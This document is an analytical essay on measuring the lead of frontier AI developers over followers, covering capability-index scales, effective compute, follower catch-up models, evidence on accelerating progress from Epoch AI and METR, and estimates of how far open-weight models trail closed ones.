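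Some gaps can still be compared on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. CAISI rated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro must be larger than its lead over Opus 4.6. Likewise, if a leader advances while its follower stands still, the gap grows. But when both have advanced, the comparison depends on the scale, because a step from 800 to 1,000 may be as large as a step from 1,060 to 1,260 on one scale and not on another. People make this kind of comparison when they claim that a gap has grown or shrunk over a year.

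Epoch AI states in its FAQ that the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, and that other things people care about, such as time horizons, may not rise linearly with the ECI.

This defence is partly right. If the formula is right, 10 more ECI points multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts (about 2.7 on the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1). Equal steps on the scale therefore have a definite meaning, but only in terms of benchmark scores, and it depends on the assumed curve. Nobody has an independent measure of impressiveness to check the claim against. A government worried about cyberattacks would still have to find out how much more damage a model can do for each extra 10 points.

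### Why a lag survives a change of scale

Measuring a lag by matching models requires only the order of the models. The invented leader from earlier has scores from January, April, July and October, and its follower reaches 100 in July and 110 in October. The table shows these models on three scales that all keep them in the same order.

| Scale | Leader's four scores | Gap in July | Gap in October | Lag in July and in October |
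|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 20 | 20 | 6 months |
| Doubles with every 10 original points | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 months |
| Flattens towards the top | 0, 20, 30, 35 | 30 | 15 | 6 months |

The gap is constant on the original scale, doubles on the second and halves on the third. The lag stays six months on all three scales because the follower's October model always matches the leader's April model. Stretching CAISI's scale could likewise turn the 460 points into almost any other number, but it could not separate V4 Pro from GPT-5 if the two really perform alike.

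Lags that use more than the order of the scores can change with the scale. For a follower at 114 in October, the interpolated lag is 4.8 months on the original scale and 5.0 on the doubling one. The difference is small because the lag must fall between three and six months on every scale. A catch-up rule that treats models within one point of each other as equal also depends on the scale, because the scale determines how large a gap one point represents.

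Trend lines can distort the measured lag more. If we fit a straight line to the leader's scores on the doubling scale (1, 2, 4 and 8) and measure the follower's lag from it, we get 5.1 months for July and 6.8 for October. The lag seems to be growing although it has not changed. A curve that suited the data would avoid this error, but choosing one requires an assumption about the scale. CAISI fitted straight lines to its ratings, so its eight-month estimate is more reliable as a comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5 than as a distance between those lines.

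The same caution applies to claims about whether the lead is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares a CAISI chart that shows American and Chinese models moving apart with one from Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly steady gap. The charts use different tests and scales, so neither refutes the other. The article also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, though CAISI did at least commit to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results.

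### Different tests, different order

DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was 3 to 6 months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. The choice of tests could explain the difference, because it can change the order in which models rank, which a change of scale can't do. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's wider set put it level with GPT-5. Faulty testing seems an unlikely explanation, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond before drawing its conclusions. Some of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst were not public, which may also have contributed to the difference.

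The size of the lag depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and in the table above hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. If those nine benchmarks were the whole set, the three on which V4 Pro trails by more than 30 points would carry half the total weight. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics and science could reasonably weight the subjects differently and find a shorter lag, while someone who cares about cyberattacks would probably find a longer one.

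Leading American models are also stronger on some tests than others. In Ho and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Adding more programming tests to an index would therefore raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, and could change which company appears to be ahead.

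Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general index, so a model might have an ECI of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using these scores to compare long-term progress between subjects, because Epoch adjusts each one to the level of the general index. The adjustment should matter much less for a lag within one subject, which depends only on which models are better at it and when they came out.

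## What does a lead in effective compute mean?

Unlike capability scores such as Epoch's and CAISI's, effective compute has a natural zero, so one model can meaningfully have twice as much of it as another. The formula is

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), and recent large models have taken 10^24 or more. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which a developer's methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, compared with a reference method. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data also reduces the compute needed.

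Suppose a leader trains on twice as many chips as its follower, for the same length of time, with methods three times as efficient. Its lead in effective compute is sixfold (2 × 3). To match the leader's model, the follower would need six times as much compute if it kept its present methods, but only twice as much if it learned the leader's methods.

Efficiency is much harder to measure than chips. To say that today's methods are 100 times as efficient as those of 2018, we need to know how good a 2018-style model would have been with 100 times the compute. Nobody trained that model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

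### From image recognition to safety policy

Early estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a result depends on the target. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If it is very hard, early methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model instead and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

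In 2023 Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework used a similar idea in an economic model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing nearly all of it. The combined quantity suits such a model because better chips, better software and more spending on chips can all increase it.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used effective compute to schedule tests of the company's models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It also aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level.

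Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but defined effective compute by performance. If a model improves as much as it would have with K times the training compute, its effective compute has risen by a factor of K. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no such metric for improvements made after the main training run, so six months' worth of them triggered a new assessment.

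### How fast does efficiency improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied how accurately 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Its statistical model treats each year's better methods as if they multiplied a language model's size and its training data by constant factors. The paper found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, which includes teaching the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

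Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scores behind the ECI, which do reflect some post-training. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute when its methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was

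exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives 4× a year, and using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×. The full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year for the typical score. The average decline, weighted toward scores with better data, was about 60-fold a year.

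The rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, so the average depends heavily on a few extreme cases. A commenter on the post argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had inflated the average because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher excluded those two models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. His overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

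Scher's figure can be far above 6× without contradicting it, because he measured catch-up efficiency, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Efficiency at the frontier is the extent to which better methods help a leader reach a capability that no model has yet. Unlike the leader, a follower knows that its goal is achievable, may know how the leader got there, and can save compute through distillation. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, which makes catch-up appear to take less compute than it does.

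Other estimates mostly fall between these. Amodei guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI opinion essay by a researcher who worked on some of the estimates, gives a guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Turning months into multiples

If physical training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, a lag of T months corresponds to a lead in effective compute of

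(g × a)^(T/12)

If physical compute grows by a factor of g = 5 a year, a round figure, and efficiency improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. The seven-month lead derived from Epoch's 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models is then a lead of 15^(7/12), or about 5×, in effective compute. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and for the case where physical compute stops growing.

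| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Seven months, physical compute growing 5× a year | Seven months, physical compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 5× | 1.9× |
| 6× | Models at the capability frontier | 7× | 2.8× |
| 16× to 60× | Catch-up to existing capabilities | 13× to 28× | 5× to 11× |

The choice of g matters less than the choice of a. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites growth of 4.1× a year for physical compute, and using that rate would lower the figures in the third column by 11%. But the last column may be closer to recent experience, since according to Epoch's essay, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

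The bottom row needs to be read differently from the others. A catch-up rate of 16× to 60× a year means that, after seven months, a follower can reproduce the leader's old model with a fifth to an eleventh of the original compute. Meanwhile the leader's training runs have grown 2.6-fold, so its newest run is 13 to 28 times as large as the run a follower needs to match the old model. This ratio rises when catching up takes less compute, so 28× is not a more secure lead than 5×. The better estimate of a lead in effective compute is 5× to 7× if physical compute is still growing quickly, and 2× to 3× if it is not.

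The same calculation can be used to find the growth rate that a given lead implies. The IFP estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a 13-month lead implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the 15-fold growth used for the top row. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year instead, the same advantage produces a lead of just under ten months.

A capability gap can be converted too. By the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, the lead in effective compute is exp(gap / k). They found that the frontier rises by 0.55 of their units a year, so seven months of progress is a gap of 0.32 units, and

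exp(0.32 / 0.168) ≈ 7

This agrees with the middle row of the table but doesn't independently confirm it, because both calculations use the same k. The same capability gap converts to an effective compute lead of 5× with the k from Llama 2 and 14× with the k from Llama 3.1. Inferring effective compute from test scores in this way only restates the capability gap and adds the uncertainty in k.

### Kimi K2.5 against GPT-5

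A few pairs of models allow a direct comparison of inputs and results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. The two models have ECI scores of 150.0 and 148.2, with uncertainty intervals that overlap almost entirely. Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about a tenth of the training compute.

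Two models with the same capability have, by definition, about the same effective compute. OpenAI had an 11-fold lead in physical compute, so Moonshot's methods must have been roughly 11 times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used for GPT-5.

Most of the 11-fold difference seems to have existed before GPT-5's release, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of progress. An 11-fold improvement in 173 days would be about 170× a year, much faster than even Scher's average. But in July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Alibaba released an open-weight version of Qwen3-235B that was already only four points behind it. Epoch estimates that this model scores 145.8 and took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fourteenth of GPT-5's compute. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 2.4 points higher than the Qwen model with about 20% more compute.

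Epoch marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But the general pattern also holds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch is more confident in its estimates for those two models. Both score about 142, and R1, released three months later, used an eighth of the compute.

Other pairs give stranger results. Epoch's figure for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher. The gap probably reflects how xAI trained Grok 4 more than it reflects Moonshot's skill. The ratio of compute between two training runs doesn't show how much the leader would have needed if it had tried to use less.

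### Merits and faults of the measure

Effective compute is a ratio scale, so a sixfold lead means the same thing whatever reference method we choose. We can also split a lead into its causes. Export controls affect the number and quality of a rival's chips, while secrecy and security slow the spread of methods. If a sixfold lead combines a factor of two from chips with a factor of three from methods, even perfect secrecy about methods protects only the factor of three.

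Each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, so a model with ten times the effective compute is not ten times as capable. With k at 0.168, a tenfold increase adds 0.39 of Ho, Denain and colleagues' units, about 70% of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The greatest practical obstacle is that leading companies rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch's May 2026 data include no figure for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data (roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment), but closed developers usually keep those numbers secret too. Because the missing figures are mostly for the leaders, a current lead is hard to calculate from inputs.

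Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for solving problems, makes compute harder to count. Scher notes that the published compute estimates generally count only pre-training. He thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute used for most of the models he studied, but says Grok 4 used a lot of post-training. If one developer's total includes a long reinforcement-learning run and another's does not, the ratio of the two totals compares different things.

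Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which takes more inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. A commenter on Scher's post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasoned at length and 41 when it did not. Training compute can't explain that difference, because both scores came from the same model. In Scher's own comparison of two Qwen models, the newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

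A deeper problem is that the two factors in the formula may not be separate. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training budget of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas could therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get larger. The figure of 20,000 is very uncertain because the extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, but the increase from 6.3 to 26 was measured directly.

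If efficiency depends on scale, a follower that copies all of the leader's methods but trains with half the compute may not get the leader's full efficiency. In the opening example, the leader's effective compute would then be more than twice the follower's, and chip controls would have a larger effect than the simple formula suggests.

The trend estimates also don't measure differences between companies. Statistical models of this kind usually assume that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, which is plainly false. Epoch's essay cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could distort the estimated rates considerably, perhaps making growth look nine times as fast as it is. The assumption is especially problematic for measuring a lead because it rules out any advantage one company has in its methods.

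### Chips left over for copies and experiments

A model's effective compute describes a finished training run, while a developer's stock of chips determines what the developer can do next, including how many copies of the model it can run. Suppose two developers have identical models, but one has 100,000 chips and the other 10,000. Neither leads in time, capability or effective compute. The developer with more chips can still serve ten times as many customers, run ten times as many copies on a problem, or try ten times as many experiments. Writers have put the American advantage over China at factors of seven and 16, and both figures describe leads in chips.

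Efficiency matters here too, but in running a model rather than training it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the two separately. In image recognition, the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. For language models, Forethought guesses that training and running efficiency both double about every six months. A developer that halves the compute needed to run its model can run twice as many copies on the same chips, even if its training methods haven't changed.

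Chips also affect how quickly a developer finds better methods. Forethought points out that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, even if AI systems do the research. Small experiments are not always a good substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations work at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A company with few chips may therefore discover such a failure only in its main training run.

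A follower can hide a shortage of chips for a while by concentrating them on one training run. If the leader uses a tenth of its chips for a run, a follower with a tenth as many chips can match that run by using all of them. The two models may then score the same, but the follower has no chips left for customers or experiments until the run ends.

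## How does a fixed lag become a larger gap when progress speeds up?

A capability gap equals the leader's speed times the lag, so a follower that stays seven months behind has more capability to make up when the leader speeds up. The frontier's 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 are more than double the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning training. At these speeds, seven months of progress comes to

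6 × 7/12 = 3.5 points

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8.2 points

The gap more than doubles although the lag hasn't changed.

METR's time horizons grow by repeated doubling, so a lag in months corresponds to a ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's. If horizons double every D months, a leader T months ahead can handle tasks 2^(T/D) times as long as the follower can. The table gives this ratio for a lag of seven months.

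| Doubling time | Basis | Leader's horizon divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | Round figure, close to METR's revised estimate for 2023 onwards | 3.4 |
| 89 days | METR's revised estimate for 2024 onwards | 5.3 |

Suppose the follower is seven months behind the leader and can handle two-hour tasks. The leader can handle four-hour tasks if horizons double every seven months, and tasks of more than ten hours if horizons double every 89 days.

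The ECI and time horizons show roughly the same recent pace. If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months.

### Three kinds of follower

This arithmetic assumes that the lag stays at seven months. Whether it does depends on how the follower makes progress. Suppose a leader has long improved by 6 ECI points a year, with a follower seven months behind, and the leader then suddenly speeds up to 14 points a year.

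The follower might repeat everything the leader does, seven months later. This could happen if new methods take about seven months to leak or to appear in published papers. The lag then never changes, but the gap grows from 3.5 to 8.2 points during the seven months when only the leader has sped up, and stays there.

A follower that relies on its own staff and chips might instead keep its old speed of 6 points a year. The gap then grows by 8 points a year without limit. The lag stays at exactly seven months for the first seven months, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached at the old speed. After that, the lag grows by about 17 days every month.

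A third kind of follower learns faster the further behind it is, because there is more to copy. In the simplest version, it closes the gap at a constant rate k, as a share of the gap per month. If the gap is G and the leader gains v points a month, then

change in G per month = v − kG

The gap stops changing when kG equals v, which gives

gap = v/k and lag = gap/v = 1/k

The eventual lag therefore doesn't depend on the leader's speed. With k = 1/7 per month, the lag is seven months at both speeds, but the gap settles at 3.5 points before the change and 8.2 points after it.

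The table compares the three followers.

| Time since the leader sped up | Repeats the leader's path | Keeps its old speed | Closes a constant share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 months, 3.5 points | 7.0 months, 3.5 points | 7.0 months, 3.5 points |
| 7 months | 7.0 months, 8.2 points | 7.0 months, 8.2 points | 5.5 months, 6.4 points |
| 1 year | 7.0 months, 8.2 points | 9.9 months, 11.5 points | 6.3 months, 7.3 points |
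| 2 years | 7.0 months, 8.2 points | 16.7 months, 19.5 points | 6.9 months, 8.0 points |

In the last column, the follower's lag shrinks before it grows again. The follower speeds up as soon as the leader pulls ahead, while it is still at levels that the leader passed through slowly. Its lag is shortest, at five months, about five months after the change, but by then the gap has grown from 3.5 to 5.9 points. An observer who looked only at the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

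The other two followers look identical on both measures for the first seven months, although one will stay seven months behind and the other will keep falling further behind. A lag measured soon after a change of pace is therefore poor evidence of how the lag will change later. Real followers presumably combine all three kinds of behaviour, since they copy some methods, invent others and depend on their own supply of chips.

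### When the leader grows exponentially

The constant-share follower behaves differently if the leader's capability grows exponentially, as METR's time horizons do. Let L be the leader's horizon in hours, growing at a rate g per month. Suppose the follower's horizon settles at a constant fraction c of the leader's. To stay at that fraction, the follower has to gain gcL hours a month. By the constant-share rule, it gains k(L − cL). Setting the two equal gives

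gc = k(1 − c), so c = k/(k + g)

The leader's horizon divided by the follower's is 1/c, and the lag is the time the leader takes to grow by that factor:

ratio = 1 + g/k

lag = ln(1 + g/k)/g

For a doubling time of D months, g is ln(2)/D. With k = 1/7 again, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four cuts the lag from 5.3 to 4.6 months but raises the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's from 1.7 to 2.2. The follower is closer in time but further behind in capability, and this time the difference is permanent.

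The result depends on whether the follower closes a constant share of the gap measured in hours or in doublings of task length. Suppose the follower can handle one-hour tasks and the leader four-hour tasks. Closing a seventh of the gap in hours adds about 26 minutes to the follower's horizon. The leader is two doublings ahead, and closing a seventh of that adds only about 13 minutes. The leader moves at a steady speed on the scale of doublings, so the earlier result applies and the lag is 1/k at any pace.

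| Doubling time | Follower closes a constant share of the gap in hours | Follower closes a constant share of the gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Lag 5.3 months, ratio 1.7 | Lag 7 months, ratio 2.0 |
| 4 months | Lag 4.6 months, ratio 2.2 | Lag 7 months, ratio 3.4 |
| 89 days | Lag 4.1 months, ratio 2.7 | Lag 7 months, ratio 5.3 |

A lag found by matching models stays the same when the scale changes, but "closes a seventh of the gap" describes a different follower on each scale. There is no obvious reason to expect real developers to follow that rule in hours, doublings or ECI points. The finding that the gap widens is more robust, because the ratio rises in both columns. Data on actual followers are needed to tell whether the lag shrinks, stays the same or grows.

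### Has the frontier sped up?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the breakpoint on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%.

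At those speeds, a seven-month lag meant a gap of 4.9 points before the change and 9.0 after it. The speeds differ from the 6 and 14 points a year given earlier because Epoch divided the data differently. The 15.5 figure covers all record-setting models after April 2024, while the 14 covers only reasoning models.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the later speed to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the breakpoint is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also randomly resampled the frontier points 2,000 times and compared a bent line with a straight one each time, using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one criterion and in about 80% on the other.

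A bent line can beat a straight one even if the true path is a smooth curve, and Epoch had not yet tested smooth curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Flexible curves can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each shape to the earlier AI models and scored it mainly on its predictions for the following six months. It then added the next observation and repeated the process.

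Epoch did this for four measures of capability. Three of them, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, two lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning programming benchmark called WeirdML, a single straight line worked best.

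Epoch also checked whether more frequent releases could create a false appearance of acceleration. A company that splits one large improvement into several small releases adds points to the graph without making faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions held when it filled in the days between releases by interpolation, and when it used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

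Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and a faster pace of progress. In Epoch's September data, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the other line stood at about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference is roughly nine months of progress at the older pace. If a follower repeats the leader's path, a jump widens the gap only until the follower makes the same jump, while a faster pace keeps the gap wider for as long as that pace lasts. DeepSeek made the jump with R1 about four months after o1-preview.

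The ECI shows one change of pace, in 2024. Since then, the public frontier has risen in a nearly straight line, with no clear further acceleration up to the summer of 2026.

METR's evidence is less settled. Its original data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. On the new tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days since 2024. For a seven-month lag, that interval gives a ratio between 2.5 and 4.0. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on a shorter period, so the ratio of 5.3 is the least certain figure in the first table. Epoch's own analysis of METR's older data found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

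METR gathered more recent evidence of acceleration during eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a rival that has stayed seven months behind Anthropic's internal models now faces nearly twice the capability gap it faced at the earlier pace.

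This estimate is uncertain. METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. One company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals. Todd raised this possibility in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend on Anthropic's own index but about on trend on Epoch's.

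### Could the tests produce the bend?

The new tests that arrived alongside reasoning models might account for part of the acceleration. Critics argue that steady progress could look like acceleration if these tests have steeper slopes than the older ones, so that the same difference in capability produces a larger difference in score. Suppose a month's improvement adds 2 percentage points on an old test and 4 on a new one. Anyone who joined the two series end to end would see the pace double when models moved from one test to the other.

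The ECI uses a separate slope for each benchmark, which corrects for this only if the curves otherwise have the same shape. It also can't correct for a change in what the benchmarks test. If newer benchmarks concentrate on the skills that developers train reasoning models for, the index gives those skills more weight than before.

Epoch's other measures partly support the critics. The mathematics index estimates each question's discrimination separately and still shows the acceleration, which counts against the simplest version of their argument. But it also joins an older test, MATH Level 5, to newer and harder ones such as FrontierMath. WeirdML, which doesn't depend on joining different benchmarks, shows no acceleration.

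Epoch explains the WeirdML result differently. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. Epoch accepts that its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

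METR's task set has a similar join. The shortest tasks come from a collection of 66 simple software actions, and most of the longer ones come from a separate collection called HCAST. METR's formula for the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each model has its own β, but the formula makes no allowance for some tasks discriminating more sharply than others. In a March review of its assumptions, METR (2026) listed that change among the reasonable ones it had not yet been able to try.

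An experiment in the same review shows how much the shape of the curve can matter. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The original curve was shallow because the model occasionally failed easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted the data and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

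METR has partly addressed this concern by dropping the 66 short tasks altogether, which changed its horizon estimates by less than 10%. The estimates therefore don't depend much on how the two collections are joined. In an earlier post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) argued that the long-run trend matters more than the horizon of any one model. Task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even fairly large timing errors should have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) supports this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, where accounting for failed human attempts and uncertain timings moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

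These checks support the long-run trend better than the recent acceleration. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the others. According to the post on limitations, a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change.

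The choice of tasks substantially affects METR's estimate of the doubling time. For the period since 2024, the older task set gave 109 days and the revised one 89 days, with a somewhat different selection of models. The shorter doubling time raises the ratio between leader and follower from 3.9 to 5.3 for the same seven-month lag. Much of that increase comes from the revision, not from anything the developers did.

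A broader criticism is that the exponential trend is almost built into the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, under the logistic formula, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. That might help explain why horizons appear to grow exponentially, but not why the doubling time became shorter, because the formula doesn't determine how soon a model that solves the next task will arrive.

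The acceleration on tests is probably real, but the ECI and METR's horizons are not fully independent evidence for it. Both combine easier and harder tasks and concentrate on work that computers can grade. If the newer tasks exaggerate progress in both, their agreement would make the acceleration look more certain than it is. Epoch's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 doesn't account for this kind of error, so the true increase in pace could be smaller than 1.3-fold.

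The acceleration may also not extend to work that is harder to grade. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

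Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on research tasks that its employees gave to AI. In that data, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A seven-month lag could therefore be a large gap on METR's tasks and a much smaller one in everyday research.

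## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

Estimates published since October 2025 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. General indexes tend to give the shortest lags and private benchmarks the longest. Tests of hacking ability mostly fall in between.

Five of the estimates in the table are Epoch AI's. TIME reported the first of these, and the two most recent are in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. The hacking study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. The separate figures for public and private benchmarks come from the 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong that compared the timing of DeepSeek's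 R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview.

| Date | Study | What it measured | When an open-weight model counts as caught up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | General performance | It performs on a par with an earlier closed model | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | The closed model's lead is not statistically significant | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | It comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons | 4 months, 8 points |
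| 2026 | LessWrong analysis | 9 public benchmarks | It passes the same score threshold | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | LessWrong analysis | 8 private benchmarks | It passes the same score threshold | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | The lag runs from the first closed model with an equal or higher score | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | It performs about as well as an earlier closed model | 4 to 7 months |
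| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | It reaches the level of earlier closed models | About 7 months |
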